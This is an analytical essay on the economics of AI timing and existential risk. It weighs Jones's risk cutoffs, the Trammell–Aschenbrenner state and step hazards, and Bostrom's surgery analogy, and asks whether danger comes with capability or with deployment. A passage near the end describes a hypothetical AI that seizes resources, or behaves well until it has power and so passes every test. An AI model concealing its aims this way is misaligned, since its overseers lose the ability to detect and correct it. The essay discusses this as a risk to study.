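Jones acknowledges that investment in safety may lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay AI until further safety work no longer helps. The value of a year roughly indicates how much that work would have to lower the risk to justify a delay. Suppose AI carries a 2% risk and gamma is 2. With no lag in the gains, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about a thirteenth, to 1.84%. With a 20-year lag, a cut of about a fortieth, to 1.95%, is enough.

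Tom Houlden made the closest earlier calculation, in an extension of Jones's model for effective altruists. He considered a six-month pause before deploying an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year. The pause lowered the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It increased welfare only when utility had low curvature and either the discount rate was low or the reduction in risk was the larger of the two. In every other case he tried, the loss from postponing growth outweighed the benefit of lower risk. But in his model growth speeds up on the day of deployment, which makes the loss from a pause about as large as it can be. A wait between deployment and growth would shrink that loss without affecting the reduction in risk, so the pause might increase welfare in some of the cases where he found that it didn't.

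Unlike a planner acting for all of humanity, real governments have rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between states, in which each state chooses its best response to its rival and pausing is rational once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. A country that holds back while another goes ahead still faces most of the danger. It should therefore compare the value of an earlier start with the risk that its own participation adds, which may be much smaller than the total risk. A delay in the economic gains reduces the economic reward for winning such a race. It doesn't reduce the military reward, which governments may care about more, if AI is useful for cyberattacks or weapons long before it raises national income.

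The formula also counts higher consumption as AI's only benefit. If AI halved the ordinary death rate from the start, Jones's cutoff for gamma = 2 would be 29% instead of 4.9%. The 2.3% figure applies to AI as a source of income and would be too low for an AI that soon lengthened people's lives.

Finally, a single risk at date zero can't describe danger that continues while people wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates step hazard, which comes with each advance to a more capable system, from state hazard, which accrues for as long as systems of a given capability exist. A pause stops new steps, but existing systems remain dangerous. An extra month of safety research is worthwhile if it removes more danger from the rest of the path than people are exposed to during that month. If the present state is dangerous enough, and advancing to more capable systems would make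 it safer, waiting could increase the total risk.

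## The argument that faster progress reduces total risk

Jones's yes-or-no model assumes that if a planner turns AI down, nothing else can ever end humanity. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, reject that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Nuclear weapons and methods for engineering viruses already exist. If the present is dangerous, stopping technological progress prolongs that danger, and new technology may end it.

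In an earlier version with the full mathematics, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) put today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, a figure often cited from Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics. Almost all of it comes from human activity, since the chance that a natural disaster causes extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At a constant 0.1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard never falls.

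With a 20-year benefit lag and gamma = 2, Jones's planner would accept up to 0.09 percentage points of extra risk to get AI a year sooner. If AI eliminated all background risk as soon as it arrived, getting it a year sooner would also prevent about 0.1 points of that risk, which would roughly double the limit. But a 10% risk from AI is as large as a century of background risk, so eliminating background risk can't by itself justify taking that risk unless the alternative is a very long wait.

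### Less time at each dangerous level

The simplest version of the argument assumes that all danger is state hazard. Call the level of technology A and the hazard at that level δ(A). Total risk, X, is the hazard added up over all future years, and the probability of surviving forever is exp(−X). Because technology passes through each level once, the sum can run over levels instead of years:

X = ∫ [δ(A) ÷ speed at A] dA

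Speed here means how much A rises in a year. Doubling it halves the time spent at each level and therefore halves the total.

Suppose humanity needs 20 years to reach safety and faces a hazard of 1% a year. Its probability of surviving that period is 82%. If faster progress shortens the period to 10 years at the same yearly hazard, the probability rises to 90%. Total risk can still fall if the yearly hazard rises for a while because faster progress reaches the most dangerous levels sooner.

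This argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero quickly enough for its sum over time to be finite. If it falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain at the present pace. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but a permanent one sometimes can, by making the sum finite. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and acceleration may only bring it sooner. For example, a civilization whose risk stays at 0.1% a year lasts a thousand years on average, while one that accelerates to a permanent 1% risk lasts a hundred.

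A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised a related worry that stagnation might be better than pressing on if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Ten years at an annual hazard of 5% would leave a 61% chance of survival, and stagnation at 0.1% would take 500 years to accumulate the same risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that stagnation is eventually worse, but someone who cares mostly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer it, if it were possible to stagnate for that long.

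### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger, by paying for pandemic monitoring, for example, or by banning a risky but profitable process. The hazard becomes

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

where x is the share of potential consumption that people keep. Technology makes the world more dangerous at a rate set by α (alpha), and giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard by about β (beta) percent. They assume that β is larger than α. If it weren't, people could never make the world safer without becoming poorer.

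At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and consumption is worth a lot to them. Once spending begins, the planner continues until the last 1% of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

Here C is actual consumption and v is the discounted value of humanity's future. With gamma = 2, the left side halves whenever consumption doubles. The value of the future eventually levels off, so the hazard has to halve as well. With logarithmic utility (gamma = 1), the left side never changes, and the hazard falls only as fast as v rises, which is too slow for long-run survival to be possible. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving in the long run only if gamma is above 1.

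A higher gamma therefore weakens the case for AI in Jones's model but strengthens the case for faster growth in this one, because extra consumption loses value more quickly as people get richer, which makes them more willing to pay for safety. A planner with near-logarithmic utility would accept a 35% risk for faster growth in Jones's model, but never buys enough protection in this one.

The hazard therefore rises and then falls, like pollution in countries that industrialise first and clean up once they can afford it. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. In the main simulation, with a gamma of 1.5, the hazard climbs from 0.1% today to about 0.16% in 25 years. It then declines slowly, by about 0.4% a year in the long run, even though safety efforts cut growth to less than half its potential. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is 65% in this simulation, and only about 3 percentage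 points of the 35% risk come before the peak.

Real governments may not behave like this planner. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, about 0.06% of world consumption, would cut that decade's risk of catastrophe by at least a twentieth. If they are roughly right, governments are neglecting an inexpensive way to reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their conclusion could weaken or reverse if policy is bad enough. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may keep doing so however rich they become.

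Late gains are a further problem because the model measures technology by the consumption it makes possible, so danger and wealth rise together in the model. If AI brings the danger 20 years before the growth, people face the new hazard with their old incomes and their old willingness to pay for safety. Expecting to be rich later helps a little, since it gives them more to protect. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, growth that starts in 20 years raises the value of the future by only 2.3%. With β = 2, as in the simulation, a planner who was already paying for safety would lower the hazard by about 1.5% in response.

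### When speed itself creates danger

Step hazard, by contrast, arises at the moment of an advance. A laboratory that trains a much stronger AI system takes a risk because nobody yet knows how the system will act. Halting progress altogether would avoid that risk, but taking the same step a year earlier doesn't change its size, provided that the people involved are equally careful.

Haste may make companies less careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the yearly hazard proportional to speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). The total risk over a given stretch of progress is then proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's one-time gamble, speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is above 1, faster progress adds risk, as it might if companies in a race skipped tests they would otherwise have run.

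The table applies these assumptions to the stretch that takes 20 years at 1% a year.

| Source of the danger | Survival, 40 years | Survival, 20 years | Survival, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard only | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| Step hazard, proportional to speed | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Step hazard, rising with the square of speed | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Half state hazard, half step hazard rising with the square | 78% | 82% | 78% |

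In the last row, making the same progress in 10 years raises the hazard to 2.5% a year, which more than cancels the time saved. Going at half speed is just as bad, because people then spend 40 years exposed to the state hazard. The safest pace lies in between. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper saying that growth can be too fast for safety, but that the safest rate is above zero if any state hazard exists. The newsletter then advises executives that risk can be outrun, which doesn't follow, because the safest rate could still be slower than the present one.

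Once the planner starts paying for safety, which in the main simulation is about 25 years away, acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This limit is 3 when β and γ are both 2, whereas before the planner starts paying it is 1. The limit rises because faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which leads the planner to spend more on protection that year. The extra spending works well for safeguards that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, but badly for equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

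For AI, the split between state hazard and step hazard is a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that each makes up half of the danger at full speed, and that step hazard is proportional to speed. In its scenario, limits on computing power lengthen the last phase of AI development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing in the extra year, the slowdown would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Safety gains would have to offset that increase for the slowdown to break even.

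### Speeding up AI without everything else

The integral also assumes that acceleration brings everything that affects the hazard forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Danger grows with technology, while safety measures improve with the calendar:

δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Suppose the level of technology at time t is A = (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, total risk is finite. If acceleration raises k above 1, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

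If t is measured in decades and the hazard is scaled to start at 1% a year, then with k = 0.5 total risk is 0.2 and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving, as in the 20-year example. With k = 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that total risk grows without limit. The chance of survival is 63% after a century and 16% after a thousand years, and it keeps falling towards zero.

AI policy may be closer to this example than to the original model. A subsidy for data centres speeds up AI, but it speeds up vaccines, disease monitoring and international agreements only if AI helps to produce them. Goff (2025) reviews the argument in *Scale and Existential Risk* and objects that the models treat technology as a single thing, even though governments can influence which technologies come first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses differential technological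 development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The paper also gives a reason to want AI early, since a superintelligent system that shared human goals could help people through the dangers of synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

In slides for an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list what someone has to believe before their result favours faster AI:

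1. AI will soon speed up technology across the board.
2. The hazard depends mainly on the state of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development.
3. Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

The paper adds that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular parts of its development. The newsletter Faster, Please! went further in *AI acceleration*, taking the paper as support for the view that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

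Weak links make the first belief doubtful for the years that matter most here. The formula behind Jones's argument implies that unlimited software would raise output by about 2%, which is one year of ordinary progress when measured by potential consumption, as in this model. Danger could rise far more, because so much else runs on software. AI would advance quickly along one dimension during the benefit lag, while the level A hardly moved.

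Faster AI progress doesn't reduce a state hazard if defences against it take just as long to build. Suppose each new capability adds 1% a year to the hazard until people have built a defence against it, which takes 20 years however fast AI advances. Each capability then contributes the same total risk whether it arrives early or late, alone or alongside others, because people are exposed to it for 20 years either way. Acceleration reduces the risk only if more advanced AI shortens those 20 years, and it increases the risk if defenders can't work on several threats at once.

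### A lower total that arrives sooner

Even if faster progress does reduce total risk, it moves some of the risk closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if technology jumped ahead by ten years today, humanity's chance of long-run survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. Their simulation also implies that the hazard would be higher for more than twenty years, adding about half a percentage point of risk, and then about 4% lower at every later date. Over centuries, the later reduction adds up to about three times the early increase. At a discount rate of 2%, though, the early increase counts for more than twice as much as the later reduction.

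That planner would still take the leap, because consumption would jump by 22% on the same day and the hazard is only about 0.1% a year. With AI, the hazard may be much higher and the extra consumption may come late, in which case the planner might decline.

Suppose, using Jones's inputs with gamma = 2, that a 20-year period with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe begins 40 years from now. A policy could make the period start today and last only 10 years, with the same annual risk. This would raise the chance of survival from 82% to 90%, so someone who cares only about long-run survival would favour it. But the expected loss for Jones's planner would rise from 23.0 to 28.3, on a scale where welfare without AI is 325, because the catastrophe would come much earlier.

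The planner compares this increase of 5.3 with the value of getting faster growth 50 years sooner. If growth rises to 10% as soon as the dangerous stretch ends, getting it sooner is worth 8.9, and the planner accepts the policy. If the rise comes 20 years after the stretch ends, getting it sooner is worth only 4.0, and the planner refuses, as it would for any lag longer than about 13 years.

In this example, acceleration makes humanity more likely to survive, but it also makes a planner who discounts at 2% worse off, because the danger comes before the prosperity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual division, in which people who worry about the distant future want to slow technology down and people who care about the present want to speed it up.

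The factual disagreement between the two positions is about how soon defences will arrive. Acceleration should lower total risk if protection arrives along with dangerous capabilities, at least while haste adds little danger of its own. There is no reason to expect this if defences need the same slow reorganisation as economic growth. The timing may differ from one threat to another. An AI that finds flaws in software can also write the repairs, although somebody still has to install them. An AI can also design a vaccine against an engineered virus, but making billions of doses requires factories.

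## The argument that waiting costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI led to cures for disease and ageing, many more people would die for every year it was delayed, whatever its effect on incomes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from this that we should develop superintelligence fairly soon. He doesn't define the term, but his argument depends on an AI that could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

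Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He argues that, for them, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Refusing to play Russian roulette leaves a person unharmed, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses a bypass will probably die within months, so the surgery may be worth a substantial chance of dying on the operating table.

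### How much risk the operation is worth

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate forever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

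(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33%.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

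A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. If s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + s)

In Bostrom's model, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year (s = 0.105), it is best to launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, the waits for the same starting risks are 2.6 and 3.9 years. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the model even at a risk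 of 50%.

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, in which the only aim is for humanity to survive until it has safe superintelligence. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds h, humanity's yearly chance of dying out from another cause. If the launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate s, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches h ÷ (h + s).

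The answer depends heavily on whose death h measures. The table assumes that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Hazard while waiting | What it measures | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | Human extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.8% a year | Today's deaths as a share of world population | 7% | 10 years |
| 2.5% a year | Bostrom's death rate | 19% | 5 months |

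(Bostrom's own formula gives eight months in the last row because it also counts the years people live while they wait.) Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait decades in a situation where launching within a year is optimal under Bostrom's model.

The middle row points to a weakness in his model. He chose 2.5% because a constant death rate of that size gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But deaths are concentrated in old age, and the 62 million people who die each year are only 0.8% of the world's population. A short delay therefore leads to about a third as many deaths as his model implies. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and if it reached 1%, the wait would be eight years instead of ten, which is still much longer than eight months.

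In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before superintelligence becomes possible from any deliberate pause between that point and deployment. He expects safety research to go faster once researchers can study the actual system, so he recommends getting there quickly and then pausing briefly. In a scenario where the capability is five years away, the best pause is nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and about 16 months if the risk would be 50%. He adds that nearly superintelligent systems could make the pause itself dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons. Doubling the death rate during the pause in his model shortens the best pause.

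### Impatience can delay the launch or hasten it

Most of the life that superintelligence might add lies centuries away, while the danger is immediate, so discounting weakens the case for a launch. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years of life with superintelligence is worth 33 years today, and an average of 40 more years without it is worth 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

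The next table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when the risk starts at 50%. For the last two columns, he assumes that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3%, life twice as good | 3%, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | Launch now |
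| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |

If AI only makes life longer, a higher discount rate always means a later launch. If risk falls 10% a year, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life also becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people don't want to put off the better years.

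This reversal requires fairly productive safety research. If life becomes twice as good, Bostrom's formula implies that a higher discount rate brings the launch forward only when the risk falls by more than about 2.4% a year. The reversal also requires the better life to begin at once. If cures and the improvement in quality both arrive 20 years after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% again lengthens the wait, from 9.8 to 13.1 years. With a lag that long, life would have to become much more than twice as good for a higher discount rate to shorten the wait.

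### Lives saved against lives risked

Jones reached a similar conclusion about health with a much smaller improvement. Halving the ordinary death rate to 0.5% a year raises his cutoff from 4.9% to 29% for gamma = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for gamma = 3.

He explains that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life don't run into the ceiling on yearly well-being. With gamma = 2, halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the maximum total discounted welfare from 350 to 7/0.015, or 467. An AI that halved the death rate without affecting growth would still have a cutoff of 26%.

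The size of the health gain matters more than whether the economy grows at 2% or 10%. Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, the cutoff for acceptable existential risk would be 9.7%, close to the higher of the two survey medians for that risk.

Making the planner in Jones's model more patient lowers the cutoff, the highest existential risk the planner will accept, if AI only raises incomes, but raises it if AI also cuts mortality. Jones shows this for a singularity with gamma = 2 by lowering time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. If AI doesn't affect death rates, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a catastrophe would destroy a future the planner values more. If AI halves death rates, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations also live longer. The 91% figure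 is so high partly because the birth rate stays fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In an example with a constant number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

### If the cures take twenty years

In both models, the health gains begin on the day of the launch. Neither Bostrom nor Jones has published a version in which these gains arrive later, but the lag formula from Jones's growth model is easy to extend to them. With gamma = 2, the gains from longer life shrink by 2% for each year of delay, compared with 4% for the gains from faster growth, because a year of life is worth at least as much to a richer person.

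| Years before growth and health improve | Cutoff, growth only | Cutoff, growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 25% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 15% |

After 40 years, the cutoff has fallen by four-fifths for growth alone and by half with health gains. If health improves after ten years and growth speeds up after twenty, the cutoff is 24%.

Health gains also raise the value of getting AI a year sooner. With a 20-year lag, a year's acceleration is worth 18 days of life per person if growth is the only benefit, but 113 days if AI also eventually halves the death rate. With the health gains included, acceleration that adds no danger of its own is worthwhile unless the chance that AI proves fatal exceeds 24%, compared with 4.8% for growth alone. This seriously weakens the argument that late gains justify caution. A planner who expects AI to halve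 mortality within 20 years should want it sooner at either survey median, unless haste makes it more dangerous.

A lag affects Bostrom's cutoffs very differently depending on the discount rate and how long AI could enable people to live. In the following table, all the danger comes at launch and people keep dying at 2.5% a year until the cures arrive.

| Life expectancy once cures arrive | Discount rate | Cures at once | Cures after 20 years | Cures after 40 years |
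|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% | 21% | 8% |
| 60 years | 0% | 33% | 23% | 16% |
| 60 years | 3% | 15% | 6% | 2% |

People who value distant years as much as near ones have little reason to care when the cures arrive, if they would live for centuries afterwards. For people who discount at 3% and expect only another 20 years of life, a 20-year lag lowers the cutoff into the range of ordinary expert estimates of the danger.

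A lag between launch and cures also changes who gains from haste. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, since they have less to lose and can't wait as long. In his view, a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour speed for the same reason. With 3% discounting and immediate cures, someone with an average of five years left should accept a risk of up to 87%, and someone with sixty years left up to 34%. If the cures take 20 years, those limits fall to 6% and 17%. A person who faces a 20% chance of dying each year has only a 2% chance of living long enough to benefit, so most of the people whose deaths make the case for speed most urgent would die before the cures arrived.

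### From a discovery to a lower death rate

AI can probably speed up the discovery of a treatment more than the trials, approval and manufacturing that follow, because much of discovery is reasoning and computation. Bostrom accepts that these later steps would delay the benefits of systems just short of superintelligence. He writes that large reductions in mortality "seem unlikely to materialize quickly", since treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people around the world. His main models leave out this delay after a successful launch, which is reasonable only if superintelligence can largely eliminate it.

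Trials of a very effective treatment might not take long. If 1% of a population died each year and the treatment halved mortality, a one-year trial would be expected to result in 50 deaths among 10,000 people given the treatment and 100 among 10,000 given a placebo. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It would take longer to find out whether the benefit lasts, or whether the treatment causes cancer after fifteen years. A superintelligence might predict such effects from a good enough model of the body, though regulators would first have to trust the model. People with a year or two to live could reasonably take the treatment before anyone knew its long-term effects, so the lag may be shortest for those who need the treatment soonest.

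Access to treatment could matter as much as testing. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter asks what happens if only 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours. If one person in ten got the treatment, Bostrom's cutoff would fall from 97% to 77% without discounting, and from 44% to 7% at a discount rate of 3%. A treatment that needs elaborate hospital care would spread much more slowly than a cheap pill, even if an AI had designed both equally fast.

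### Future generations

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier writing helped to found longtermism, now counts only people alive today. Many people also care that extinction would prevent every later life. One forum critic observes that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality.

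In the forum, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth about ethics, though it may be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks it describes voters and governments better than neutrality towards all possible future people does, since they spend far more on the living. He may be right about budgets, but a government that spends little on people in the distant future can still regard the end of its country as a disaster.

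Even modest concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. Another commenter reran Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

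The same critic objects to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By that measure, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, even though it guarantees survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that raising life expectancy doesn't by itself make such a risk acceptable, and that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

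### Consent

Surgeons ask for consent before they operate, and Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Medical consent gives each patient a veto, but Häggström (2025) had already acknowledged, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that giving everyone a veto over large engineering projects would in effect prohibit them. Any weaker requirement exposes some people to a risk they refused. He concludes that AI companies need collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

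Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis can inform a decision without settling who should make it. A doctor who works out the odds for a patient is still useful when the patient has the final say. But the analogy is limited, because developing advanced AI would be like a single operation on eight billion patients with different prognoses and feelings about risk. An average over all of them can't show that the operation is in a healthy 25-year-old's interest.

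### Do people want a thousand years?

Critics also doubt that people value extreme longevity as much as the model assumes. Häggström guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom gives some evidence that people value life more than outsiders assume. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But people who are strongly attached to their next year of life, as these patients were, can still have little interest in living for centuries.

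The exact figure of 1,400 years matters less than it seems to. Bostrom told a forum critic that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, and with 3% discounting even immortality would raise the cutoff only from 44% to 45%. Whether AI defeats ageing at all matters much more, as shown by the gap between 60 years and 1,400 in the table above.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to extend lives, and the lives lost by waiting for it are only those that weaker AI and ordinary medicine could not have saved in the meantime. Several commenters object that Bostrom's main models leave out any other route to a much longer life. He considers the possibility separately and agrees that progress in longevity medicine, including progress that came from less general AI, would be a reason to wait. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within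 five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of dying than ten years of waiting carries now.

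## Does danger begin with capability or with deployment?

Jones expects AI's dangers to arrive years before the economic growth it brings. That can happen only if an AI system can do great harm without the slow reorganisation that growth requires. The danger could begin at any of three points.

| Point at which danger begins | What has changed by then | Wait before the large economic gains |
|---|---|---|
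| Training and testing | A company has a capable model, but only its staff and invited testers can run it | The whole benefit lag, plus some months |
| Release | Outsiders can use the model, either as customers or by downloading it | The whole benefit lag |
| Dependence | Organisations across the economy rely on the model for important work | Perhaps little or none |

Companies have usually released models within months of training them, too soon for discounting to matter. The distinction between training and release still matters, because if a model is already dangerous in the laboratory, keeping it from the public delays its benefits without removing the danger.

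The gap between release and dependence may last decades, so it can affect how much risk is acceptable. With gamma = 2 and faster growth 20 years away, Jones's planner accepts a risk of up to 2.3% if the danger comes today, and up to 3.2% if it comes with the growth.

### Why danger might wait for deployment

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that danger begins with deployment. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. They restated their central claim in a newsletter of the same name: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed."

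Some researchers distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world. A model gets its power from the accounts, machines and authority that people give it. On this view, people could build more capable models and still prevent a catastrophe by limiting what those models control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on making sure that a powerful system would act in human interests.

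Organisations hand over power to AI slowly when mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals more cautious, which delays both the benefits of AI and the point at which one faulty system could harm patients everywhere.

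A dangerous system would also have to get past this caution. In one thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would notice and shut it down long before anyone gave it a factory to run.

This works only if behaviour in small tasks predicts behaviour in large ones. A system that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to help researchers detect it. They may be right, but then safety depends on how well researchers can detect deception, and slow adoption helps only by giving them more time to improve.

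They also say they are describing the median outcome, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. A planner who can accept a risk of only 2% or 3% could agree with them about the median and still reject AI, because the decision depends on what happens in the unlikely cases.

### Harms that grow with dependence

Some dangers arise only once AI is widely used. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe two in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. If one model becomes dominant, a subtle flaw in it affects every organisation that uses it. And when many AI agents act in a connected system such as a financial market, one failure can set off others. Testing a single model in a laboratory would not reveal either problem.

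People could also lose influence gradually, without any attack or malfunction. Officials who have followed an AI's advice for twenty years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, and by the time they objected, they might have no practical way to undo those steps.

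Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as concentration of power and mass surveillance matter far more than an AI takeover. They doubt that these harms could end humanity. But a permanent loss of human control over the future would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

If most of the danger comes from deployment, the gap in time between the harm and the economic gains shrinks, because both depend on adoption. Some gap may remain, because companies can come to depend on a technology before they see the gains from it. Factory owners installed electric motors decades before they redesigned their factories to get the full benefit, and a company today can give an AI agent access to its bank account long before it has worked out how to profit from the agent.

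### Attackers don't have to reorganise anything

Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand the attacks that succeed.

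Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism on experience with software security. Automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, and the tools became a standard part of defence. During the transition, though, 15-year-olds could for a while take major shopping sites and search engines offline. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan want to strengthen defences at the physical steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products more carefully.

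But defence is also a kind of deployment. A hospital has to find its security flaws, test the repairs and install them without interrupting patient care. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that are poorly defended now, and complain that governments have invested too little in resilience. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

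Slow deployment delays defences as well as economic gains, while attackers can begin at once. The view of AI as normal technology therefore suggests that the danger from misuse will start early rather than late, unless defenders get a head start. Companies can provide one by giving defenders access to a new model before everyone else. The head start will be short, because Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

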